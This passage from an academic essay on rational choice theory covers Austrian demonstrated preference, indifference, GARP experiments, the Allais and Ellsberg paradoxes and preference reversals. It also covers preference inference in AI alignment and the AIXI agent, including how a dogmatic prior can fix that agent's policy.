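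This rule led him to reject Samuelson's theory of revealed preference. Samuelson combined choices from different times, and Rothbard objects that this requires the person's ranking to stay the same. He accuses economists of confusing constancy with consistency. Someone is consistent if her ranking is transitive at a given time, and constant if she keeps the same ranking over time. It isn't irrational to change one's mind. On this view, the shopper who bought (2, 4) one week and (4, 2) the next simply preferred each basket in the week she bought it.

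The shopper's purchases can't rule out that her ranking changed between them, but under Rothbard's rule no series of purchases could be inconsistent. We needed three purchases to find a cycle among rice, lentils and oats, and under his rule each one demonstrates part of a separate ranking. We also couldn't use a shopper's first two weeks of purchases under the rule to predict how many apples she would buy in the third. Rothbard knew that some economists kept the assumption that preferences stay constant because they thought utility theory would be useless without it. He accused them of giving up truth for a "spurious usefulness".

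Economists could instead treat constancy as a hypothesis that is more plausible over ten minutes than over ten years. They could also adapt Wallis's method to the swim, the shower and the beer to get several comparisons from one action. Anna marks her choice in each of three pairs on a form, and we give her the option she marked in one pair drawn at random. Her marks can still form a cycle, even though she hands in the form at a single moment.

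Rothbard might answer that she has demonstrated only a preference for handing in that form. But this argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to contracts. In *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, a critique of Mises and Rothbard, Caplan (1999) asks whether two people who sign a contract demonstrate a preference for its terms or only for writing their names on a piece of paper.

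### Rankings without quantities

The economist Lionel Robbins believed he could judge that his preference for a Rembrandt over a Holbein was far weaker than his preference for a Holbein over a Munnings. Rothbard adopts Oskar Lange's answer that choices reveal the order of the paintings but not the gaps between them. He concludes that utilities are ranks and that nobody can divide one rank by another. He therefore calls absurd the textbook theorem that, for a consumer in equilibrium, the ratio of two goods' marginal utilities equals the ratio of their prices.

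Caplan replies that Rothbard misreads the numbers, which record only an order, like those for Anna's umbrella and raincoat.

The theorem still holds too. Suppose the utility of *a* kilos of apples and *b* kilos of pears is *a* × *b*. At the basket (2, 4), a little more fruit adds utility at a rate of 4 per kilo of apples and 2 per kilo of pears, a ratio of 2. Squaring the utility function leaves the order of baskets the same and changes the rates to 64 and 32, but their ratio is still 2. This ratio is the rate at which the shopper would be willing to swap pears for apples, which depends only on her ranking of baskets.

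Rothbard has a stronger case against expected utility, where the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. However, von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred those gaps from choices between lotteries, and someone who chooses a guaranteed prize over a lottery demonstrates a preference in Rothbard's own sense. To reject their method, he has to object to combining choices made at different moments, or to the probabilities.

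Mises and Rothbard also reject the assumption, which economists make when they use calculus, that people respond to infinitely small changes. They are surely right about people, but Caplan points out that Rothbard's own supply and demand curves need the same assumption. If goods come in whole units and prices in whole cents, sellers might offer two more units than buyers want at $1.01, while buyers want one more unit than sellers offer at $1.00. No price would then balance supply and demand.

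### Lotteries and elections

Mises distinguishes two kinds of probability. In class probability, we know how a whole class of events behaves, but nothing about a particular event except that it belongs to the class. A lottery ticket is the standard example. In case probability, we know some of the factors that will determine a particular event but not others. Mises holds that only class probability can be expressed as a number. Caplan illustrates the difference with Al Gore's chances in the American election of 2000, which happened only once and so gave no frequency of Gore winning.

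Rothbard applies the distinction to business. A firm can insure against fire because insurers know how often buildings burn, but its owner can't insure against misjudging next year's demand and has to rely on an understanding of that particular situation.

Caplan objects that every event is unique if we describe it fully. Dice are always rolled at a particular time, in a casino that is more or less honest, so we always know more about a roll than that it is a dice roll. If uniqueness rules out numerical probabilities, it rules them out for dice too. Caplan also asks how anyone could choose between $10 for certain and $100 with a probability that can't be measured.

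The objection about dice is the stronger of the two. Someone can turn down the $100 without having an exact probability in mind, just as she can judge a box too heavy to carry without knowing its weight. Caplan himself quotes Burks, a writer on probability, who thought it was a distortion to put precise numbers on every uncertainty.

Mises uses probabilities to describe how often something happens in a class of events, while Savage uses them to describe how a person is disposed to bet. If someone's preferences between bets on the election satisfy Savage's postulates, his theorem gives her a probability for Gore winning, even though the election happens only once. To deny this, Mises would have to show that people's preferences between such bets don't satisfy these postulates. He couldn't show that by reflecting on the concept of action, because it depends on what people actually prefer.

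Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, raised a different problem. He argued that people sometimes don't know there is anything to find out, which is why discoveries surprise them. Caplan thinks ordinary probabilities can explain the surprise, since someone who wins a one-in-a-million jackpot is surprised too. He cites an imagined exchange in which a defender of this view says the Trojans could have given a probability to "some military trick" before they saw the wooden horse. Even if they could have, they still wouldn't have known to look inside the horse.

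### A hundred pounds of butter

According to Rothbard, every action demonstrates a strict preference. A person who was indifferent between two things couldn't choose between them, so indifference never appears in action and belongs to psychology.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in 1977 that Austrians need the concept of indifference themselves. The table of apples works only if the apples are interchangeable. If their owner cared which one he ate, they would be different goods, and we couldn't speak of a first, second and third unit of the same good. But calling them interchangeable seems to mean he is indifferent between them. Wysocki (2021), in *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, adds that Austrians can't avoid the problem by defining "units of the same good" as units that are each worth less than the last, because that would make the law of diminishing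 marginal utility true but trivial.

The economist Walter Block answered Nozick in 1980 by arguing that indifference exists, but only before action. In his example, a man owns 100 one-pound packs of butter and gives up the 72nd. Before the question of giving one up arose, the man valued them all equally. Once he had picked the 72nd, he owned two goods: 99 packs he wanted to keep and one he valued less.

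Hoppe (2005), in *A Note on Preference and Indifference in Economic Analysis*, finds this ad hoc, since the packs were butter before the choice and are still butter after it. His own answer relies on the philosopher John Searle's idea that an action has a preferred description, which depends on what the person thinks he is doing. Someone walking to Hyde Park may also be moving towards Patagonia, but that isn't what he thinks he is doing. Similarly, if the packs are alike to the seller, his action is to give up a pack of butter for a dollar, not to give up the 72nd pack, so he demonstrates only that he prefers a dollar to a pack.

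Hoppe treats a harder case in the same way. A mother sees her two sons, Peter and Paul, drowning and can rescue only one. She loves them equally. If she rescues Peter, she demonstrates that she would rather save one child than none, and she need not love Peter more to make this choice.

The example of the dinner guest and the last apple raised the same problem of how to describe the options. Wysocki borrows a test from the philosopher Derek Parfit, under which a description should leave out any detail whose absence would not have changed the person's decision. Thoma's second condition on describing options is similar.

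This answers Nozick, mainly by conceding his point. Wysocki agrees that Austrians need indifference to say what a good is, and denies only that people choose between things they are indifferent between. But the answer weakens demonstrated preference. An observer who sees the 72nd pack sold can't tell whether the seller liked it less than the others or just wanted the money. To know which preference the seller demonstrated, we have to know what he thought he was doing as well as what he did.

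### A mother with her eyes closed

Block (2022), in *Response to Wysocki on indifference*, stands by his distinction between before and after a choice. Suppose a robber demands one of your three identical bottles of water and you grab one at random. According to Block, you are then no longer indifferent, because you have revealed that you prefer the other two.

Wysocki asks why your attitude should suddenly change. If three apples are equally good for every use, their owner can use them in any of six orders and be equally satisfied. Yet by Block's reasoning, he prefers whichever order he follows to the other five. Wysocki also points out that a customer has to enter a café with one foot first. If she leads with her left, Block seems committed to saying she prefers entering that way.

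Block (2024), in *Response to Wysocki's Rejoinder to Block on indifference*, concedes that leading with the left foot isn't purposeful action. He argues that the customer probably couldn't say which foot it was, whereas a grocer could point to the pack he had sold. But this shows only that the grocer noticed which pack he picked up, which he could do without liking it any less than the others. Block's argument also relies on what the grocer would tell us, which is the kind of evidence Rothbard distrusted.

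The sharpest disagreement is over a version of the drowning case in which the mother closes her eyes and grabs the nearest son, who happens to be Peter. Block still deduces that she prefers saving Peter to saving Paul, because she keeps hold of Peter when she could safely let go and take Paul. He accepts that she doesn't know which son she is holding, and says she might be thinking about ice cream for all a praxeologist can tell.

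Wysocki calls this methodological behaviourism, since her beliefs and aims no longer play any part in what she is said to prefer. Block denies this, saying that he looks to behaviour to find out what people prefer and, unlike the behaviourists Rothbard criticised, does not reject preferences. He also challenges his critics to describe any action that would unmistakably show indifference.

The charge seems right in the case where the mother closes her eyes. Mises's conditions for action include an expectation about what the action will achieve, and she expects to save a son but has no belief about which one. Saying that she prefers Peter is like concluding that Sam prefers wasabi by the spoonful because she ate some, mistaking it for avocado cream. Block ascribes this preference to the mother without considering what she believes, though he hasn't rejected mental states in general.

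Block is right, though, that a single rescue can't demonstrate indifference. With the butter, we could run a better test by offering the grocer a penny to hand over a different pack. If he would take the penny no matter which pack he had picked up first, any preference he has among the packs is worth less than a penny. The test never proves exact indifference, but it comes close enough for most purposes. It also requires us to compare several choices, real or hypothetical, and to assume that his ranking stays the same across them. Rothbard rejects that assumption in his objection to Samuelson. Part of the Austrians' difficulty with indifference therefore comes from their decision to examine one action at a time.

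### Sweaters and ice cream

Mises liked to tell his students that a strict behaviourist watching Grand Central Station would see people hurrying back and forth at certain times of day, but would miss that they were going to work or going home. Caplan uses the example against Mises, arguing that if there is more to an action than bodily movement, there may also be more to preferences than action.

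He gives two examples from his own experience. When he buys clothes, he picks one colour, but he often knows he wouldn't mind tossing a coin for it. He can also want ice cream at a particular instant, although no action could show it, because the instant will have passed by the time he finds a vendor.

On the clothes example, Hoppe replies that a person who doesn't care about colour and gets a green sweater has chosen a sweater over, say, a shirt, but hasn't chosen green. He and Caplan therefore agree about her state of mind. They disagree about whether to say that she chose green over blue, which is largely a matter of words. An economist could adopt Hoppe's wording and still draw a curve through all the baskets that a shopper ranks equally.

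The ice cream is a harder case for Rothbard, because it involves a preference that exists without any action. He needs to exclude such preferences to conclude that every voluntary exchange increases social utility. A neighbour may envy the two people who trade, but Rothbard dismisses envy that nobody acts on as "moonshine" for the praxeologist. Caplan replies that if we can't know that outsiders object to an exchange, we also can't know that they don't, so we should be agnostic about whether it increases social utility.

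Megger considers five interpretations of the claim that only demonstrated preferences matter. He defends one, that only these preferences influence what happens in the economy, but thinks it is too weak to support Rothbard's conclusions about welfare. This interpretation is plausible, since a wish for apples won't change their price if it never affects what anyone does. But how many apples a shopper will buy if the price falls next week depends on preferences she hasn't yet had occasion to demonstrate.

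## How well do these models fit what people do?

An economist can offer a shopper many sets of prices in one sitting, so that her tastes have little time to change. As in Wallis's method, the economist can then pick one of the shopper's choices at random and carry it out.

Experimenters have used this method to test whether people's choices fit any stable ranking, and many people's choices do, or come close. Expected utility theory fits less well. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, analysed three large experiments and found many people whose choices fit some utility function but not expected utility.

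### Tokens, crisps and levers

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether generosity follows a stable ranking. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide between themselves and another, anonymous student. The number of points a token was worth depended on who ended up with it, and each point was worth 10 cents. In one problem, a student divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if she kept it and 2 if she passed it on. She therefore gave up half a point for each point the other student received, and this ratio varied from problem to problem. Most students faced eight problems, and a group of 34 faced eleven.

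Only 18 of the 176 students broke GARP, and for 14 of those a tiny change in their choices would have removed the conflict. Three had an Afriat index below 0.95, the threshold Andreoni and Miller used when they claimed that over 98% of the students were consistent. The test was fairly hard to pass by luck, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random broke GARP on the eight problems and 95% did on the eleven. Predictive success, the real pass rate minus the random one, is about 0.69 for the eight problems and 0.80 for the eleven.

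The students' rankings differed a lot. Forty kept every token, 25 always gave both people the same payoff, and 11 passed tokens on exactly when the other person would gain more from them. In an extra test, some students could reduce both people's payoffs if they disliked how the tokens had been divided, and 23% showed this jealousy. Their choices count against the common assumption that people always want more money, but a jealous person can still have a stable ranking.

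Young children do less well. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry showed schoolchildren and undergraduates 11 menus, each with three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice. The participants circled their favourite combination on each menu, had two chances to change their minds, and took home their choice from one menu. For comparison, the researchers simulated people who picked at random from the choices participants had made.

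| Group | Share with no GARP violations | Average number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 children aged about 7 | 26% | 4.3 |
| 42 children aged about 11 | 62% | 2.1 |
| 55 undergraduates | 65% | 2.0 |
| Simulated random choosers | 2% | 8.3 |

The researchers found no correlation between consistency and mathematical ability. They had first tried economics lecturers and graduate students as the adult comparison group, but these people knew the theory and mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing themselves. Most took as much as they could of one good and none of the other, knowing that this would guarantee that they passed the consistency test. Their choices fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking didn't reflect which snacks they liked.

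People may also do worse when there are more goods to compare. In 1997 Reinhard Sippel had 42 students choose among eight goods under ten budgets. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 57% of them violated GARP, but Andreoni and Miller put the figure at 95%.

The economist John Kagel and colleagues ran simpler tests on rats and pigeons. An animal's income was the number of times it could push levers for food, and the experimenters changed a food's price by changing how much of it each push released. According to Harbaugh and colleagues, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons ate less of a food when its price rose, even though they still had enough pushes to get their old diet.

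An animal could pass this test without preferring anything. Suppose a rat has 100 pushes and splits them evenly between two levers, ignoring what comes out. If every push releases one pellet, it gets 50 pellets of each food. The first lever then starts releasing half a pellet per push, and the rat gets 150 pushes, just enough for its old diet. If it still splits its pushes evenly, it gets 37.5 pellets of the first food and 75 of the second. Like Bronars's random shopper, it now gets less of the food that takes more pushes per pellet.

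### Consistency and wealth

Students may be unusually consistent. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. For example, a person might be offered 80 points in one account, 40 in the other, or any mixture in between. The computer then paid out one of the two accounts, picked with equal probability.

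The average Afriat index was 0.881, so the researchers had to ignore savings of up to about 12% of the budget to make a typical person's choices consistent. An earlier group of students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices and so had more chances to be inconsistent. In the Dutch sample, younger people and those with higher incomes or more education were more consistent on average.

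Someone could get a perfect score without choosing well. If a person puts every point in the first account, her choices fit a ranking on which only that account matters. But both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so when the second offers twice as many points, she gives up a larger prize for no better chance of winning. To catch this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the accounts were swapped. The average index for the combined choices was only 0.733. Many people had a fairly stable ranking of the options but didn't make good use of the stated probabilities.

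The researchers also found that consistency was associated with wealth. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher on the consistency index for the person who managed the money was associated with 18% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education, age and other factors. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across their analyses, and it hardly changed when they controlled for income in earlier years. They concluded that the experiment measured a general ability to make decisions.

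More recent evidence counts against a single ability of this kind. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar test to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and compared their scores with their purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. People who were consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket than other customers, on any of four indices. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks, about risk, giving and food, and their scores were moderately correlated across the tasks.

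Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may involve several different skills. The supermarket records may also measure it less well, since a family that wants more stew in winter can look inconsistent over two years. The Dutch correlation with wealth may well be real, but it doesn't show that people who pass the laboratory test make consistent decisions everywhere.

### One hundred tickets

The best-known evidence against expected utility comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one common version, you hold one of 100 numbered lottery tickets, all equally likely to win, with the following prizes.

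| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because D's 10% chance of winning is barely worse than C's 11% chance and D's prize is five times as large.

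No utilities fit both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring A to B requires

U(1 million) > 0.10 × U(5 million) + 0.89 × U(1 million),

which simplifies to 0.11 × U(1 million) > 0.10 × U(5 million). Preferring D to C requires 0.10 × U(5 million) > 0.11 × U(1 million), which is the exact opposite.

These choices break the sure-thing principle, since A and B differ from C and D only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same. The choices are consistent with a stable ranking of the four gambles, namely A, B, D, C, and they aren't evidence against probabilistic belief, because everyone knows the chances. The failure is therefore in the rule for combining probabilities with utilities.

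We can save the rule by describing the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may feel much worse than getting nothing when you would probably have got nothing anyway. If so, "nothing" in B is a different outcome from "nothing" in D, and the contradiction disappears. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends the theory this way, arguing that it can easily accommodate people who care about risk or regret. As with the dinner guest's apple, though, we need independent evidence of the regret.

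### An urn with unknown colours

Daniel Ellsberg described a different problem in 1961. In Schwarz's version, an urn contains 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball at random, and you choose between gambles on its colour.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £1,000 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
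| D | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they would rather win £1,000 than nothing, the first preference means they think red more probable than green. The second means they think "green or blue" more probable than "red or blue". But blue is part of both, so they must also think green more probable than red.

This result is worse for the theory than Allais's. The gambles have only two prizes, so changing their utilities can't help as long as £1,000 is better than nothing. Dropping the rule that people average utilities doesn't help either, because anyone who takes whichever gamble she thinks more likely to win will still choose A and C, or B and D, unless two chances are equal. If we infer beliefs from bets, as Savage did, no assignment of probabilities can represent the beliefs of the people who produced this result, though they may still have a stable ranking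 of the four gambles.

The obvious explanation is that people prefer to know the odds. A has a one-in-three chance of winning and D has a two-in-three chance, while the chances for B and C depend on the unknown mixture. Schwarz suggests that this preference could save effort, since someone who sticks to known odds doesn't have to work out how probable green and blue are. If this explanation is right, people value £1,000 from a gamble with known odds slightly more than £1,000 from one with unknown odds, and their beliefs may still be probabilities. So the choices count against assuming both that people's beliefs are probabilities and that their utilities depend only on money. We would need other evidence to tell which assumption to give up.

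### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preference reversals challenge the idea of a stable ranking more directly. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested which of two bets people prefer, both by asking them to choose one and by asking what price they would sell each for. One bet offers a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one.

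Suppose Anna chooses the safer of two bets, but would sell it for as little as 4 euros and the riskier one for no less than 6. If these prices are accurate, she is indifferent between the riskier bet and 6 euros, prefers 6 euros to 4, and is indifferent between 4 euros and the safer bet. By transitivity, she prefers the riskier bet, even though she chose the safer one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from poor experimental methods, such as weak incentives. In 1979 they published better-controlled experiments meant to make it disappear, but it persisted.

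These reversals suggest that choosing and pricing don't measure the same ranking. People may think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose and about the size of the prize when they set a price. But experimenters usually encourage honest prices by drawing a random offer, which the participant accepts if it is at least her price, and this procedure is itself a lottery. Someone who breaks the independence axiom might do best by naming a price that differs from what the bet is worth to her, even if she has a stable ranking. So some reversals may be further evidence against expected utility rather than transitivity.

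### Do people want to obey the axioms?

Savage's first reactions to Allais's gambles followed the usual pattern. After setting the gambles out as lottery tickets, he reversed his preference between C and D and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, expected utility could still be a good theory of what they are trying to do.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with money at stake. They explained six axioms, including transitivity, independence and contraction consistency, and a participant could adopt any of them as a rule that would determine some of her choices. If she adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, for example, she would automatically get A over C. The researchers also included the opposite rules, such as one that would give her C over A, to check whether participants would accept any rule they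 were offered.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants adopted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time, and 60% of participants adopted all six axioms. Participants then chose between lotteries and often broke axioms they had adopted, about as often as people who hadn't adopted them. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

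These averages hide large differences between axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data, allowing for each participant having made many choices. They found that people were more willing to correct violations of a real axiom than violations of its opposite for contraction consistency and transitivity, but found no reliable difference for independence and the other three axioms. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study of independence, participants revised 31% of the conflicting choices to fit the rule they had adopted, whether that was independence or its opposite, which suggests that many were just making their choices consistent. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on contraction consistency with 451 people, which confirmed the original result but found a smaller effect.

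Transitivity and contraction consistency are conditions for having a ranking, while independence turns a ranking of lotteries into expected utility. People may therefore see inconsistent rankings as mistakes but see nothing wrong with Allais's choices. Bayle and colleagues suggest instead that violations of independence are harder to recognise because they involve combinations of lotteries. Other evidence favours the first explanation. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse found people often stood by choices that broke the axioms and thought them reasonable in the circumstances. Savage's change of mind may therefore not be typical of how people respond to violating independence.

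### Modelling how people decide

Even someone who wanted to maximise expected utility would often be unable to. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457", which follows from facts about arithmetic that you already know. An ideal Bayesian agent would therefore be certain of the answer and collect the money, but most people would not. Storage is also a problem, because an agent may need more than a quadrillion probabilities to represent every combination of answers to just 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

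The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that we instead model the procedure people use, given their limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate. He called such people boundedly rational. One of his procedures is satisficing, in which a person looks through the options until she finds one that is good enough. The woman who bought the first good-enough laptop on the page was satisficing. Simon's model drops the claim that she picks the best laptop, but it still includes mental states, namely her standard for what is good enough and her belief that this laptop meets it.

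Schwarz defends rules of thumb, like habits, as a way to reach the best act with little calculation. If calculation takes time, a person who can turn left or right will generally do better by taking the better road than by stopping to work out which it is. This is true, but she has to know which road is better. Unlike an ideal agent, an actual person doesn't already know this and needs a procedure for guessing. Simon wanted to find out what that procedure was.

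Another way to allow for human weakness is to add random errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a formula that AI researchers often use to infer what people want from what they do. It is the one economists use for the commuter who sometimes cycles and sometimes takes the bus, with an added number β that says how reliably the person picks the best option:

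P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the option).

At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart systematically from expected utility, and Allais's gambles show why this matters. If the utility of nothing is 0, A's expected utility exceeds B's by 0.11 × U(1 million) − 0.10 × U(5 million), and C's exceeds D's by the same amount. The formula therefore gives a person the same probability of choosing A over B as of choosing C over D. If she would choose A 70% of the time, she should also choose C 70% of the time. Adding more noise moves both figures towards 50%, but can't make her favour A in one pair and D in the other.

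Prospect theory, introduced by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, does better because it includes some of these systematic patterns. It assumes that people can give too much or too little weight to certain probabilities, and that they mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that we can just keep adding known biases to a model, since we may have missed important ones. Learning the biases from behaviour faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the chess player who may be trying to lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour "resource-rational" models, which assume that people make good use of limited time and computing power. Such models would give us a reason to expect some mistakes and not others, but we would have to know what those limits are.

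They also argue that people often construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and that some values may resist comparison on a single scale. The GARP experiments can't rule this out. Andreoni and Miller's students had to divide their tokens in every problem, so they couldn't answer that they hadn't decided how much fairness mattered. A student who made up a rule for the first problem and stuck to it would satisfy GARP as easily as one who had held the same view for years.

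### Predicting choices without utilities

Marcel Binz and colleagues took a very different approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained Llama 3.1, Meta's large language model, further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The result, Centaur, takes a description of a task and the participant's choices so far, and gives probabilities for the next choice. The researchers didn't give it a utility function or a set of beliefs to attribute to the participant. For people whose choices weren't in its training data, it predicted better than psychologists' specialised models in almost all the experiments. It also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task.

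Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers replied that matching people's answers doesn't make Centaur a theory of how they think. For example, they pointed out that it could repeat back strings of digits far longer than people can normally remember. Centaur's predictions also benefit from data on each participant's earlier choices. If a student has kept all her tokens seven times, she will probably keep them the eighth time, and a model can learn this without any account of why.

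Centaur's success weakens the argument that belief-desire models must be roughly right because they predict well. It also suggests that the specialised models were missing regularities in people's choices. But it doesn't show that people lack beliefs and desires. Anna and her brother had identical umbrella records for different reasons, and a model trained on those records would have predicted both perfectly. Centaur may also have something like utilities inside it, since the researchers let training determine how it represents people.

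Rawat and Rust compare models that only copy or summarise behaviour with models that infer preferences from it. The difference matters most when circumstances are new. Copying can work well if the records include enough variation. Denmark, however, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has changed so little that past sales are a poor guide to what Danes would buy if it were much lower. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and calculated how they would respond to different taxes. They found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol could raise more revenue, reduce carbon emissions and make most citizens better off.

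A model that only predicted sales couldn't support the last of these claims, because it wouldn't estimate how much people value having a car. To make that claim, Gillingham and colleagues had to assume that owners choose what serves their preferences. If some owners buy cars the way the man with the files chose candidates, the model may predict sales correctly and still be wrong about who would be better off.

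## What does AIXI assume, and where does it differ from a human agent?

The economists who studied Danish car owners had to infer what people wanted from what they bought. This isn't necessary for AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, because Hutter stipulated what it wants and what it believes at the start. Its choices follow from these, except when two actions are equally good. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer program can work out its choices exactly, but Hutter meant it as a standard for judging other agents. It is also an extreme case of the belief-desire model, so comparing it with a person helps show which of the model's assumptions matter.

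### Hutter's equation

AIXI takes turns with its environment. At each step it performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can up to some final step, m. If a stands for an action, o for an observation and r for a reward, its action at step t is

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{o_t, r_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m, r_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

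Here "arg max" picks the action that makes everything after it as large as possible, and the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m. The parts are easiest to follow from right to left:

- U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment, because it turns a list of actions into a list of observations and rewards. A program that fails to reproduce what AIXI has observed so far drops out of the sum, and this is how AIXI learns.
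- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. If we wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, this would be our chance of writing q. Shorter programs therefore count for more. Ray Solomonoff had proposed such weights in 1964 for predicting sequences.
- The expression in brackets is the total reward from now until step m. AIXI ignores anything later.
- The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum assumes that AIXI will then choose its best action in the light of what it has seen.

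This is the calculation from Anna's umbrella table on a huge scale. The programs are the states, their weights (scaled to add up to 1) are the probabilities, and total reward is the utility. Anna could give rain any probability she liked, but AIXI's probabilities depend only on the lengths of programs and what it has observed.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly, as the best policy for a single "mixture environment" that averages all the hypotheses. It also proposes a related agent, AIQI, which predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps and has no separate model of the environment. So even an idealised agent of this kind doesn't need the beliefs about states of the world that Savage's agents have.

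### Trying the right-hand lever

Suppose AIXI can pull a left or a right lever, and only two programs fit what it has seen. Realistic programs would be much longer.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Share of total | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generous | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

With one step left, pulling left is worth 0.3 and pulling right is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so AIXI pulls left.

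With two steps left, pulling the left lever twice is worth 0.6. If AIXI tries the right lever first, it finds out which environment it is in. There is a 0.2 chance that it gets 1 and can pull right again, for a total of 2, and a 0.8 chance that it gets nothing and switches to the left lever for 0.3. The expected total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64, so it tries the right lever. Hutter didn't have to add a term for curiosity, because an agent that maximizes expected total reward already seeks information when it expects the later gain to exceed the reward it gives up.

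Now suppose the generous program needs 6 bits. Its share of the total weight falls to 1/17, and trying the right lever first is worth only about 0.40. AIXI pulls left both times and never discovers whether the right lever was better. Trying the right lever would be worthwhile only if AIXI had at least seven steps left.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a description depends on the language. The program for the generous environment takes 6 bits on this machine but could take 4 on a different universal machine. Hutter's definition doesn't specify which machine to use.

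### Priors that can fix AIXI's behaviour

The choice of machine determines AIXI's prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. Solomonoff's method of prediction also depends on the machine, but if a sequence of zeros and ones follows a computable rule, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar guarantee is possible for AIXI.

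Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow almost any policy we choose. It is built around a policy that a computer could carry out, such as "always pull left", and an environment that enforces it. This environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell", once the agent departs from it. The prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. This prior is legitimate for AIXI because it still gives some weight to every computable environment.

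The theorem says that the chosen policy's next action is the only best one for AIXI, under these conditions:

- a computer could carry out the policy;
- AIXI has followed the policy so far;
- according to the ordinary mixture, continuing to follow it is worth more than ε, on a scale from 0 (no reward ever again) to 1 (the maximum reward forever).

Always pulling left is worth 0.3 on this scale, so we can set ε at 0.2. The hell environment then has five sixths of the total weight and the ordinary mixture has one sixth. Even if the ordinary mixture predicted the maximum reward forever after a pull on the right lever, pulling right would be worth only 1/6, or about 0.17. AIXI therefore pulls left. It never gets evidence against the hell environment, because both hypotheses predict the same results while it keeps pulling left, so their weights stay at five sixths and one sixth.

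The policy can be poor. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets one bit in three right has an average reward of 1/3. That is enough for a dogmatic prior to make AIXI keep following it, even though guessing at random would average 1/2.

If AIXI has a finite lifetime, the result covers every policy, computable or not. We could already fit any deterministic policy of Anna's by tailoring her utilities, but here we keep the goal fixed and tailor the beliefs. If we knew that an agent maximised expected reward over all computable environments, but not which prior it used, we could predict almost nothing about what it would do.

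### In what sense is AIXI the best agent?

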